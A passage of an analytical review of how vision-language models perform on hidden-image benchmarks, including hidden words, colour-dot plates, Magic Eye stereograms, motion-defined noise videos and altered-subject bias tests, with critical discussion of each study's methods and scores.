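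Liu's team also replaced real words with anagrams, and accuracy on the shrunken pictures fell by 34.8 points. Rearranging the letters changes the shapes a little too, but much of the fall probably happened because the language model had been filling in unclear letters from its knowledge of words.

### Digits made of coloured dots

For *HueManity* (2025), Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues wrote a program that draws new plates, each with two characters. It fills a 900-by-900-pixel picture with dots, gives the dots inside the characters one colour and the rest another, then randomly varies each dot's colour and lightness. They produced 83,850 plates and tested nine models on samples of 1,000 in May 2025.

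GPT-4.1 did best, reading 33.6% of the two-digit numbers and 3.0% of the plates that mixed letters and digits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read 0.4% and 0%. Sixteen people averaged 99.4% and 93.3%, and most of their errors on the mixed plates were confusions such as "s" for "S". Six of the nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude, read every number in plain white on black, so the digits themselves weren't the problem. *ColorBlindnessEval* (2025) uses a closer control that keeps the dots, pairing each of its 500 plates with a copy that shows only the dots of the number.

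Some models do better on published plates. Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods*, used the original Ishihara test. GPT-4o read the number that people with normal colour vision see on 19 of 21 plates (90.5%), while the other five models scored between 0% and 71.4%. The plates are more than a century old and their answers appear in many books and web pages, so GPT-4o may have recognised some of them instead of reading the dots. The only model to take both tests, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT), read 52.4% of the original plates but only 8.1% of the two-digit numbers on the new ones. This drop doesn't prove that the model recalled the original plates, because the new ones may also be harder, and some of the originals show only one digit.

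Shrinking the images also helped some models with the dots. In a test on 100 plates, reducing the width from 900 to 300 pixels raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 49% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 18% to 39%, but Qwen VL Max stayed at 1%. Grover's team takes Qwen's result as a sign of a fundamental defect in its perception. However, they stopped at 300 pixels, where the dots are still 3 to 10 pixels across and the pattern has hardly blurred. At 64 pixels, where many hidden words become readable, a typical dot would be about one pixel across. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether stronger shrinking would help Qwen.

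The team also suspects that the architecture of VLMs is at fault, because training didn't help. After they trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, on 500 plates, it still read none of them, and its score on plain text fell from 80% to 0%. But the training was very short, with only 1,500 views of plates. An ordinary image-recognition network, ResNet-50, learned the task to 96.5% after 60,000 views (2,000 plates, seen 30 times each). It is also doubtful that the plates predict how useful a model is in practice. Grover's team reports a correlation of 0.82 between scores on the mixed plates and users' ratings of seven models, but at least three of the seven scored 0%, so the plates can't be used to rank those models against each other.

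### The Turing Eye Test

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put both kinds of picture into one test and trained a model on them more successfully. Their Turing Eye Test has four parts:

- HiddenText has 150 pictures in which small images form a word that is readable only from a distance.
- 3DCaptcha has 150 pictures of characters twisted in depth and drawn on curved surfaces.
- ColorBlind has 150 dot plates, with extra dots that partly share the colour of the character.
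- ChineseLigatures has 40 pictures in which several Chinese characters merge into one.

The 15 models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and include Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1. On a single attempt, every model scored 0% on the first three parts, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Seed-1.6 got any of the 40 ligatures right, with one each. With 32 attempts per picture, where one correct answer was enough, no model exceeded 5% on any part. Giving the models three worked examples barely helped, except that Gemini reached 20% on the ligatures with 32 attempts. The results list no human scores, so it isn't clear how hard the plates with confusing extra dots are for people.

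In the training experiment, Gao's team updated different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B while keeping the others fixed. "Adapter" is another name for the projection. The scores are for single attempts.

| Part updated | HiddenText | 3DCaptcha | ColorBlind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language model only | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Adapter only | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |
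| Vision encoder and adapter | 82.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Everything | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% |

This is strong evidence that the bottleneck is in the encoder. It also answers the suspicion about architecture, at least for dot plates, because an existing VLM learned to read them. But the trained model didn't do well on held-out tasks in a different visual style. Similarly, when Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 2,500 of their pictures, it improved on hidden characters but not on other hidden patterns. Liu and colleagues' mask-recovering network coped with new scenes and outlines, but on pictures from one other version of ControlNet it led to only 4.8% correct answers, compared with 22.6% with Tu's filtered copies. Filters need no training pictures, which may be why they work better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

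### Whether reasoning can recover the word

Gao's team argues more broadly that a VLM compresses a picture into a form close to text before it starts to reason. In their view, this compression destroys spatial detail that written reasoning cannot recover, so they propose a new architecture that reasons on the picture itself.

They support this with a formula for the largest possible error:

prediction error ≤ *L* × (encoding gap + projection gap)

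The encoding gap is the distance between what the encoder produces and an ideal description that contains everything the question requires. The projection gap is the part of the encoder's output that can't be reconstructed after the projection, and *L* is a constant that depends on the task. This formula only sets an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that any error must occur. To show that, Gao's team assumes that the projection moves pictures with the same meaning but different geometry very close together. But if the projection shrinks a difference from 30 to 0.3, a later layer can restore it by multiplying by 100. The information is lost only if pictures with different answers become indistinguishable.

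The training results also contradict the argument's claim about projection. When the team updated only the encoder and left the projection and the language model unchanged, the model read 86.7% of the hidden words, so the projection doesn't necessarily destroy them.

Shrinking the picture is an even simpler counterexample to the claim that models need a new architecture, because it adds no information to the picture and changes nothing in the model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0% on HC-Bench at full size and 100% on the hidden words after shrinking, its encoder can represent those words and its language model can read them, but it fails to extract them from a picture full of competing detail. In their own test, Gao's team also found that accuracy on HiddenText rose as they reduced the resolution. They interpret this as a sign that models rely on coarse meaning over fine structure. But a hidden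 word is itself a coarse structure, so the result fits the filtering explanation at least as well. They also report that shrinking a picture and enlarging it again lowered accuracy, which is puzzling because models that start at 0% can't score any lower.

A narrower version of their claim is well supported: once a model has encoded the full-size picture, further reasoning in text rarely helps. When Tu and colleagues told models to imagine squinting and viewing the picture from far away, Qwen3-VL-8B's score went from 16.7% to 17.5% on textures and from 3.8% to 3.9% on scenes. Gao's results with 32 attempts per picture also support this. Reasoning can fill in a few unclear letters, as the anagrams suggest, but it needs some letters to start from. It could help much more if it led the model to blur or crop the picture and look again, as agents with image tools can.

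These results don't show that the encoder's output lacks the word when the image is at full size. The studies mostly rely on attention maps, which don't show what a model extracts from the areas it weights. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to name the hidden word from the encoder's output. If the classifier succeeded, the language model would be failing to use information it receives. Shrinking the image also doesn't solve the problem of the twisted characters or the ligatures, because the difficulty lies in their shapes and there is no fine scenery to remove.

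### Scores from November 2026

Models released in the second half of 2026 appear to have no published scores on HC-Bench, HueManity or the Turing Eye Test. The most recent results come from *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a broader collection of 2,813 pictures in 12 families, including hidden words, phrases and animals, dot plates, animals drawn in keyboard symbols, and abstract portraits of real people. Eleven VLMs averaged 18.68% across the families, and the best reached 29.69%. They averaged 78.39% on ordinary animal photographs, so they could usually name an animal when nothing concealed it.

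Seven people scored 66.43% on a sample, much lower than the 99% in Tu's study. Some of the families test more than eyesight, since a person has to know the Chinese idiom or recognise the face in the portrait. The 37-point gap between people and the best model is large, but it is an average over very different tasks and doesn't show the gap for hidden words or dots alone. Pu's team also tried such pictures as a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. People solved 66.07% of the 16 challenges and three VLMs averaged 20.83%, so a website that used it would reject about a third of human attempts and accept about a fifth of the models' attempts.

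## Stereograms and shapes visible only in motion

Magic Eye pictures and some videos of drifting noise hide a shape that has the same average brightness and grain as its surroundings. The shape can be found only by comparing two views in a Magic Eye picture, or different moments in a video. Blurring can bring out a word hidden in a landscape, but it doesn't help here. People read the videos almost perfectly, while models released up to early 2026 did little better than guess. There is hardly any evidence about how models do on Magic Eye pictures.

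### Two views of the same dots

A person's eyes see a scene from slightly different positions, so a nearby object lines up with a different part of the background in each eye's view. The sideways offset between matching points is called disparity, and the brain computes depth from it. In the 1960s, Béla Julesz showed that disparity alone is enough to produce a sense of depth. His random-dot stereograms consist of two squares with the same random dots, except that a patch in one of them is shifted a few dots to the side. Each square alone looks like noise, with no outline, shading or perspective, but when each eye sees a different square, the patch appears to float in front of the rest or sink behind it.

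Christopher Tyler and Maureen Clarke described in 1990 how to combine both views in a single image, the autostereogram, which the Magic Eye books soon made popular. The image repeats a strip of random colours across the page. If the viewer looks through the page, as if at something behind it, each eye lands on a different copy of the strip, and the brain treats the two copies as two views of one surface. Where the strip repeats after a shorter distance, the surface looks nearer. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *NeuralMagicEye*, give the approximate rule:

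repeat distance = *s* × (1 − β(1 − *d*))

Here *s* is the repeat distance of the farthest surface, *d* is the depth, from 0 for the nearest surface to 1 for the farthest, and β sets the range of depths. If *s* is 8 pixels and β is 1/8, the nearest surface repeats every 7 pixels.

### Shifting a row and subtracting

For example, in a row of 30 pixels with these repeat distances, the first 16 pixels could be two copies of ABCDEFGH, where each letter stands for a colour. The hidden shape covers pixels 17 to 24, where each pixel copies the one 7 places to its left. From pixel 25 onwards, each pixel copies the one 8 places to its left, as in the rest of the background.

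| | Pixels 9–16 | Pixels 17–24 (shape) | Pixels 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row | ABCDEFGH | BCDEFGHB | BCDEFG |
| The row shifted by 8 | ABCDEFGH | ABCDEFGH | BCDEFG |
| Difference | all zero | none zero | all zero |
| The row shifted by 7 | BCDEFGHA | BCDEFGHB | CDEFGH |
| Difference | none zero | all zero | none zero |

Shifting the row by 8 and subtracting cancels the background and leaves the shape, and shifting by 7 does the reverse. In a picture made only of black and white dots, single pixels would often match by accident, so a decoder compares short runs of pixels. The blogger simedw (2026), in *Building a Magic Eye Generator and Decoder*, describes one that tries every distance *d* at each position and keeps the one with the lowest score:

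score(*d*) = Σ |*I*(*x* + Δ*x*, *y*) − *I*(*x* + *d* + Δ*x*, *y*)|

*I* is the colour of a pixel, and the sum runs over a small window around *x*. The best distance is the repeat distance at that point, which gives the depth.

The arithmetic is trivial for a program but unusual for a vision encoder. A patch from inside the shape contains the same sort of random colours as any other patch. To find the shape, the model has to compare patches a strip's width apart, almost pixel by pixel, which it can't do if the encoder has already reduced each patch to something like "multicoloured noise".

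### A network that learned to read them

Zou's team showed that a neural network can learn the task. They made depth maps of objects from a library of over 50,000 3D models, hid each map in an autostereogram, and trained a network to recover it. They added a layer called a disparity convolution, which shifts and subtracts at every distance up to a quarter of the picture's height and passes on the differences. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the recovered maps scored 0.90, compared with 0.39 for the better of two open-source decoders. The network also worked on blurred, overexposed and heavily compressed pictures, so some loss of detail before the encoder needn't make the task impossible.

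An ordinary image-recognition network learned to name hidden digits with 96.2% accuracy without the special layer and 98.7% with it. The layer helped more with hidden 3D objects, raising accuracy from 48.1% to 66.8%. Even a network given the depth maps directly reached only 77.3% on those objects. A standard network can therefore learn to read simple autostereograms if it is trained on enough of them. VLMs are probably trained on very few, and those come with captions rather than depth maps.

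The trained networks may not recover depth the way people do. Zou and colleagues adjusted an image until their network recovered a chosen depth map from it. The resulting image had no clear repeating pattern and people could see no depth in it, but networks with quite different designs could still decode it.

### Magic Eye pictures and current models

No published study appears to have tested VLMs on autostereograms, so it is unclear how hard the task is for them. The closest evidence is an informal trial from March 2026, in which simedw showed three models an autostereogram of a plus sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an eraser and GPT-5.4 a seahorse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a decoder much like the one above and recovered the plus sign. One picture is too few to rank the models, and Sonnet relied on code, so its success is little evidence of how well its vision encoder works.

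An older anecdote is even less relevant because it shows a failure to make an autostereogram rather than to see the shape in one. In AI Weirdness' *Hidden 3D Pictures*, with screenshots from April 2024, ChatGPT responds to a request for a Magic Eye dolphin with a plainly visible dolphin and says it is hidden. ChatGPT had passed the request to a separate image generator and never looked at the result.

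Human performance would also be an awkward standard for such a test, because some people find autostereograms very hard even after a lot of practice, and people whose eyes don't work together may never see the depth. A fair comparison would need to check first that each volunteer can see a sample autostereogram, and to report how many can't. It would also need to show the models the plain depth maps to check that they can name the shapes.

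### Words made of drifting noise

Motion can reveal a hidden shape, much as the difference between the two eyes' views does in a stereogram. People tend to group things that move together, which Gestalt psychologists called common fate, so a patch of specks that drifts against its surroundings stands out as a shape. In *Time Blindness*, Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) used this effect to build SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which each frame on its own looks like noise.

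Their program starts with a mask, such as a word or the silhouette of a deer, and two fields of random black and white specks, each one to three pixels across. The pixels of frame *t* follow this rule, where *v* is the speed in pixels per frame:

inside the mask: pixel (*x*, *y*) = foreground noise at (*x*, *y* + *vt*)

outside the mask: pixel (*x*, *y*) = background noise at (*x*, *y* − *vt*)

Specks inside the mask drift up and those outside drift down, and specks that leave at one edge of the frame return at the opposite edge. A still frame shows no boundary because the grain is the same inside and outside the mask. Shifting and subtracting also works here. Moving one frame up by *v* pixels and subtracting it from the next cancels the foreground, except near its edges, and moving it down instead cancels the background.

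The collection has 210 videos of text, 184 of objects and 57 of dynamic scenes. The scenes come from depth maps of real footage, with specks that move where the depth is within a chosen range and stay still elsewhere. Six people watched every video and typed what they saw. They averaged 98.9% on text, 98.2% on objects and 94.3% on scenes.

All 29 models in the results table scored 0%, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. The prompts stated that the content was visible only through changes over time, and one version gave step-by-step instructions for finding regions that move differently. Models had to name the content without a list of options, so blind guessing would also score close to zero. Their answers were unrelated to the videos. Some answers were timestamps or repetitions of the prompt, and Qwen models kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup".

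The models did much better when the researchers did the motion analysis for them. Upadhyay's team used a standard optical-flow method, which estimates how each part of an image moves between frames, to find the boundaries between regions that moved differently. They then drew these boundaries over the noise. With this help, GPT-4o got 59.1% right overall, including 83.3% of the objects, and Qwen2-VL-7B got 51.5%. Both stayed below 4% on the dynamic scenes, where limbs and other moving parts break up the boundaries. So for text and objects, the models mostly had trouble extracting the shape from the motion, rather than naming it.

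### The signal-to-noise threshold

Upadhyay's team also measured the strength of the hidden signal. One measure compares the difference in average motion between the shape and the background with the variation in motion within each. For text, this ratio averages 8.3 decibels (dB), or nearly seven to one.

A second measure gives −39 dB for the same videos, but this low figure doesn't show that the text is hard to see. The measure divides the strength of the motion boundaries by the variance in brightness of a still frame, and these have different units. If the program stored brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the result would rise by 48 dB, even though the videos would look the same.

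The team reports a sharp threshold for detection. Accuracy on text was about 0% below 2.5 dB and 85.7% above it, with similar jumps at 6 dB for objects and 9 dB for scenes. This is hard to reconcile with the 0% scores, because the benchmark's own text averages about 8 dB on both measures of motion, well above 2.5 dB, and no listed model read any of it. In describing the threshold, the team doesn't name the models that scored 85.7% or say which of the two measures it used. Until the team explains the discrepancy, the threshold is poor evidence about what models can detect.

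### Training on the noise

To test whether the models merely lacked practice, Upadhyay's team trained InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on up to 1,100 of these videos. Both still scored 0% on new ones. The team then tried two large vision networks, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, on the easier task of distinguishing videos with hidden content from videos of plain noise, using 64-frame clips. Validation accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

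The experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues don't adequately support their conclusion that current architectures can't extract this kind of information. DINOv3 had little chance of detecting motion because it encodes each frame separately, and this setup combined the frames by averaging, which discards their order. V-JEPA 2 is designed for video, so its failure is more interesting, but it reached only 52.3% even on the 100 videos it was trained on. A large network can usually memorise 100 examples whatever they show, and each of these videos had its own pattern of specks to memorise. V-JEPA 2's failure to do so suggests that the training went wrong at least as much as it suggests that the motion was inaccessible.

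The team reports 0% for Qwen3-VL-8B on this yes/no task. Half the videos contained something, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. The model probably gave no usable answers. Failed training runs are also weak evidence of a permanent limit, since Gao's team trained a VLM to read coloured-dot plates after Grover's team had tried and failed.

There is better evidence that the type of network matters. *Time Blindness* cites 2024 work by Matthias Tangemann and colleagues on separating moving random dots from their background. A model of motion-sensitive brain cells matched people at this task, while 40 deep networks for estimating motion failed. Such noise is evidently difficult for many trained networks, but a fairly simple mechanism can handle it.

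### Whether the models received the motion

Many systems pass only a sample of a video's frames to the model, often about one per second. A few stills don't capture the motion people use to read the word, so it would be unfair to call a model that gets only those stills "time-blind". Upadhyay's team tested this objection by lowering the frame rate for three people and four models.

| Frames per second | People | Four models |
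|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The people's scores show that nobody can read these videos at one frame per second, so the objection is serious. The models' scores don't fully rule it out, because a model's software may sample a video saved at 30 frames per second and pass only some of the frames to the encoder. Also, none of the four models tested (GPT-4o and three small Qwen models) is recent.

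Sampling frames doesn't erase all the information. The same two noise fields move throughout a text or object video, so a program that finds the right shift can match much of the background even between frames a second apart, which people can't do by eye.

*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test and includes later models. It uses 600 three-second videos, made to serve as CAPTCHAs, each with six possible answers. One third of the videos show text that drifts against a background of similar dots, and another third show rotating 3D objects made of dots. The rest show human actions as moving points of light among distracting dots. Thirty people, each tested on a subset of the videos, averaged 99.6% accuracy.

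The main experiment ran in a web browser, where the models worked from screenshots. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16.8%, 15.3% and 13.8%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Seven of the ten models got exactly 13.5% on the text videos, probably because they clicked the same default option every time. GPT-5.4 reached 20.8% with its own computer-control tool. These results show that such agents would fail the CAPTCHA as set up, but they don't show that the models can't process motion, because a screenshot contains none.

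In a second experiment, the team gave the models frames directly, at ten per second (about 30 per video). They also tested versions with the distracting background removed. The table shows the best score among the ten models in each category.

| | Text | Rotating objects | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, with background | 21.5% | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| Models, without background | 100% | 78.5% | 33.2% |
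| People, with background | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| People, without background | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best overall score with the background was 20.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash. If ten models all guessed, the best would be expected to score about 19%, so Gemini may have done slightly better than guessing. The models failed even with 30 frames to compare. However, people watched the videos at 30 frames per second, and on SpookyBench their accuracy on text fell from 95.8% at 20 frames per second to 35.8% at 10. Their accuracy on these CAPTCHAs might also fall at the rate the models received, so the gap of nearly 80 points would probably be smaller if both saw the videos at the same rate.

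No model was right on more than a third of the action videos without a background. Camouflage can't be the reason, because every dot is in plain view. The low frame rate probably isn't either, since ten frames per second should be enough to follow a person's limbs. Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures to trouble interpreting the sparse dots as an action.

Other work suggests that some models receive information about motion but don't use it. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) tested nine video models with two to seven billion parameters. A simple classifier could read the direction of motion from the models' internal activity with 75% to 98% accuracy, but seven of the nine models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. For LLaVA-Video-7B, the classifier was 95.3% accurate, while the model's own answers were 27.6% accurate. Only Qwen2.5-VL, at 45.1%, and Qwen3-VL, at 66.6%,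 did clearly better than guessing. Missing frames can't explain the low scores in this test. However, naming a direction is much simpler than recovering a word from two opposing drifts, so models may fail at an earlier stage on the noise videos.

Models have trouble with motion even in videos that aren't made of noise. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), people correctly identified a camera's movement 98% of the time. Eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3% on a six-way choice, where guessing gives 16.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

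Frame sampling is therefore enough to explain the browser results and may explain some of the zero scores on SpookyBench, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between people and the models tested.

### Newer models and frames processed by code

The project page for *Time Blindness* (2026) still listed the same models when Upadhyay's team presented SpookyBench at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026. Models from the second half of 2026 appear to have no published results on SpookyBench or the motion CAPTCHAs.

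Some newer models do use motion in easier videos. *Watch, Don't Glance* (November 2026) asked questions about computer-generated clips of visible objects. Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemma models lost about 14 points when they received only the last frame. Gemma-4-31B lost about 10 points when the frames were shuffled, so it was using their order and not just the extra pictures. The general claim that VLMs are blind to time is therefore out of date, but these results don't show whether the models could find a shape that isn't visible in any single frame.

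A model that can run code can also solve the problem by shifting and subtracting the frames itself. The best-known example involves Ghost Font, a web tool by Eric Lu that turns a typed message into drifting noise. According to Creative Bloq's *This optical illusion font was created to baffle AI*, his announcement had almost 18 million views in three days. Each video also contains the faint static decoy text "written in Ghost Font", which a model may report as the hidden message.

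Users have posted conversations in which newer chatbots, including GPT-5.6, recovered the typed message from a recording by analysing the motion with code. Other reported successes are doubtful because the tool's default message is "Ghost Font", so a model that found only the decoy could seem to have read it. Typing a new phrase, as Tom's Guide's *Someone created a 'Ghost Font' that humans can read but AI can't* suggests, avoids this problem. These trials show that code can be enough to read such a video, but not how often models use it without being told to. Running SpookyBench with all the frames and a code tool would measure that, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

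## Mixed collections of illusions, impossible objects and altered pictures

Some benchmarks mix classical illusions with dot plates, impossible objects, odd photographs and line puzzles, and combine the scores into one average. That average is a poor measure of how models handle illusions, because the parts measure different things. By late 2025, the best models were almost as accurate as people on familiar geometric illusions, but they still failed at a task that involves no illusion, miscounting the fingers on most hands with one extra or missing.

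### Six categories in VIA-Bench

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions in six categories. The team tested more than 20 models available by mid-November 2025. People averaged 93.30%. The best model was Gemini 3 Pro with 69.23%, followed by OpenAI's o3 with 60.20%.

The geometric category includes lines that seem to tilt and impossible objects such as the Penrose triangle. The colour category includes figures like the checker shadow and Ishihara-style dot plates. The motion category has still patterns that seem to drift or pulse. In the "gestalt" category, the model has to find the odd one out among many similar objects. The general category has photographs and paintings that mislead through perspective or composition, such as leaves that look like birds. The anomalies are mostly hands and feet with extra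 or missing fingers or toes. Some of the pictures come from the Turing Eye Test.

| Category | Questions | Guessing | GPT-4-Turbo, no image | Gemini 3 Pro | Best other model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 162 | 29.63% | 61.11% | 81.23% or 89.88% | o4-mini, 97.16% | 98.75% |
| Motion | 156 | 32.69% | 87.95% | 69.87% or 99.36% | Qwen3-VL-30B, 96.28% | 100% |
| Gestalt | 117 | 23.08% | 35.04% | 79.32% or 83.76% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65.81% | 96.58% |
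| General | 129 | 32.56% | 24.81% | 61.24% or 67.91% | o3, 67.75% | 91.47% |
| Colour | 201 | 28.36% | 25.87% | 53.33% or 56.82% | o3, 51.84% | 85.57% |
| Anomalies | 239 | 28.45% | 2.85% | 43.51% or 44.49% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40.42% | 87.45% |

The two scores for Gemini 3 Pro come from two ways of reading the same answers. The published percentages imply the numbers of questions.

A model can score near the top in one category and no better than guessing in another. OpenAI's o4-mini got 97.16% of the geometric questions right, less than two points below people, but only about 27% of the gestalt questions and 28% of the colour questions. Its average of 55.19% is far from its score in any of these three categories.

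The geometric illusions are nearly solved in their familiar form, with o4-mini scoring 97.16%. A typical question is whether two marked line segments are equal. GPT-5's results on VI-Probe showed that a model can do very well on such figures and still fail once they are altered, so o4-mini could have recalled most of its answers.

### Good scores without a picture

Hou's team also measured a blind baseline by giving GPT-4-Turbo the questions and answer options without the images. The model scored 87.95% on the motion illusions. This category includes the question "Is the image moving or pulsing?", and the correct answer is always no because every picture in the collection is still. People scored 100% for the same reason. They may see the pattern drift, but they know that a still picture doesn't move.

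Several models that did receive the images scored far below chance on these questions, including GPT-4o (20.13%), GLM-4.5V (13.21%) and the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 (4.49%). A bias towards "yes" is unlikely to explain this, because the team randomly reversed the wording of yes/no questions. The models probably took questions about whether the pattern physically moves as questions about how it looks, and reported that it seems to move. If so, they lost marks for describing the illusion correctly.

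The motion category also changes the ranking. Over all six categories, Gemini 2.5 Pro came sixth with 55.01%, about five points behind o3. Without the motion questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro would average 56.7% and o3 54.1%, which would put Gemini second. The blind baseline, a model that didn't see the images, would fall from 39.61% to 29.9%, close to guessing. With the motion questions included, six of the models that saw the images scored below this baseline.

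GPT-4-Turbo's 61.11% on geometric illusions is a milder case of the same fault. It could answer many of these questions because "equal", "parallel" or "impossible" is usually the right answer for a figure in a collection of illusions. o4-mini's 97.16% should therefore be compared with 61.11%, rather than with the 29.63% expected from guessing.

On the anomalies, the blind baseline (GPT-4-Turbo without the images) was only 2.85%, because the usual number of fingers is almost always the wrong answer and recalling it doesn't help. The chat version of GPT-5 scored between 0.25% and 2.26%, no better than that baseline.

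### Two readings of the same answers

The researchers asked models to end with a line such as "Answer: [B]" and scored the responses in two ways. A program searched each response for a letter in that format or a similar one. Separately, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, read each response and decided which letter the model had chosen.

The two methods usually agreed to within a point or two, but not for Gemini 3 Pro on the motion illusions. The program marked 69.87% of its answers correct, well below the human score, while the judge marked 99.36% correct, practically the same as the human score. Hou's team doesn't explain the gap. One likely cause is that the program also accepted any standalone letter from A to D as an answer. If it ignored capitalization, it would read the "a" in "this is a still image" as answer A.

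The judge isn't fully reliable either. Its instructions included the model's response but not the question or the options, so it had to guess the letter whenever a model answered only in words. The program's score can also be higher than the judge's. The smaller InternVL3.5, in thinking mode, scored 33.13% on colour by the program's count and 20.70% by the judge's.

Gemini 3 Pro's headline score of 69.23% is the mean of the two scoring methods. The program alone gives 64.75% and the judge alone gives 73.70%, so the model trails people by 29 or 20 points, depending on the method. Anyone comparing a newer model with the published figure needs to know which method produced each score.

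### Step-by-step reasoning

Hou's team tested whether models do better when told to reason before answering. The team used a short instruction to think step by step and a longer one to examine the picture, identify the relevant details and compare each option with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.01% without either instruction, 54.86% with the short one and 54.32% with the long one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.00%, 48.98% and 47.10%, respectively.

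Such reasoning changed the average by less than one point in every case, so it would be more accurate to say that it made no difference than to conclude, as the team does, that it often lowers accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before answering without being told to, so the instruction had little to add. The InternVL3.5 models offer a better comparison because the team ran them with thinking off and on. The smaller model scored 52.73% without thinking and 52.85% with it, and the larger one scored 37.36% without and 37.60% with.

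The changes in Qwen's average are small because larger changes in individual categories cancel out. With the short instruction, its score on motion illusions rose from 78.97% to 93.72%, because it reasoned that a still image can't move, which required no closer look at the picture. Its score fell by six points on the gestalt questions and by four on the anomalies.

In one published example, Qwen3-VL-30B chose 25 as the number on a dot plate, reasoning that 25 is often the answer for plates of this type. Even if 25 is correct, this is little evidence that the model can read the plate. Gemini 2.5 Pro described tracing a 2 and a 9 on the same plate, although 29 wasn't among the options. As with the hidden characters, reasoning in text didn't make up for a poor reading of the picture, and here it made a wrong reading sound more convincing.

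### Extra legs and extra stripes

Like an altered illusion, a picture of a five-legged dog shows a familiar subject changed so that the usual answer is false. The picture isn't an illusion, because nothing around the fifth leg makes it look like anything else. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a large test from familiar subjects changed in this way in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, presented at the ICLR conference.

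The collection includes pictures of 91 animals with one extra leg added by an image generator, all checked by hand. It also has cars and shoes with changed logos, such as Adidas shoes with four stripes instead of three, and altered flags and game boards drawn with code. Each picture comes in three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images. The questions are neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

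The main experiment tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025. The team added GPT-5 later.

| Topic | What changed | Mean of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12% | 4.76% |
| Logos | Number of stripes, rings or similar parts | 6.13% | 14.95% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25% | 25.83% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25% | 84.72% |
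| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26% | 18.15% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 18.15% |
| Illusions | Half original, half altered | 50.87% | 48.48% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 30.72% |

Across all topics, 75.70% of the five models' answers matched the usual answer, such as four legs for a puma. Their average accuracy of 17.05% is inflated by yes/no questions about illusions, half of them unaltered. On the other six topics, the models averaged 11.4%.

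All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. The team reasonably takes this as proof that the models know the subjects, but it doesn't show that they can count the parts, because a model that knows pumas have four legs can answer without counting.

The patterned grids are the counting task closest to a real illusion. The number of circles or tally marks in each cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell, and the question is about that cell. The team invented the grids, so no model can know the answer from text. Even so, more than half of the wrong answers were the number the pattern predicted. The surrounding cells mislead, as the fins do in the Müller-Lyer figure, although the models may have inferred the number from the pattern instead of misperceiving the cell.

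### The illusion subset

For the illusion topic, Vo's team drew six classic figures, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo, in their original form and in an altered form that reverses the correct answer.

| Model | Originals | Altered figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.17% | 5.05% |
| o3 | 91.67% | 9.09% |
| o4-mini | 90.40% | 12.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.16% | 26.52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.68% | 65.91% |

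The overall result of 50.87% is close to random chance, as the team says, but the answers aren't random, since the three OpenAI models gave the textbook answer about nine times in ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the altered figures than on the originals, as Claude Haiku 4.5 later did in VI-Probe.

The subset therefore confirms the main VI-Probe result with different drawings and older models. Its results don't distinguish recall from response bias, because it has no separate scores for control images.

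### Missing the leg or ignoring it

The counting tasks are better evidence of recall, because Vo's team could change how familiar the subject seemed without changing the picture. When the question named the subject, o4-mini's accuracy on the chess pieces fell from 44.10% to 15.62%. The pieces were just as visible, so the name must have affected the model's answers. Across all seven topics, naming the subject lowered accuracy by 7 points for o4-mini and 2 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

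Removing the background instead raised the five models' average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. The team attributes this to the loss of cues that identify the subject. That probably explains part of the change, but they also cropped the photographs to the relevant part, which gives the model less to search through.

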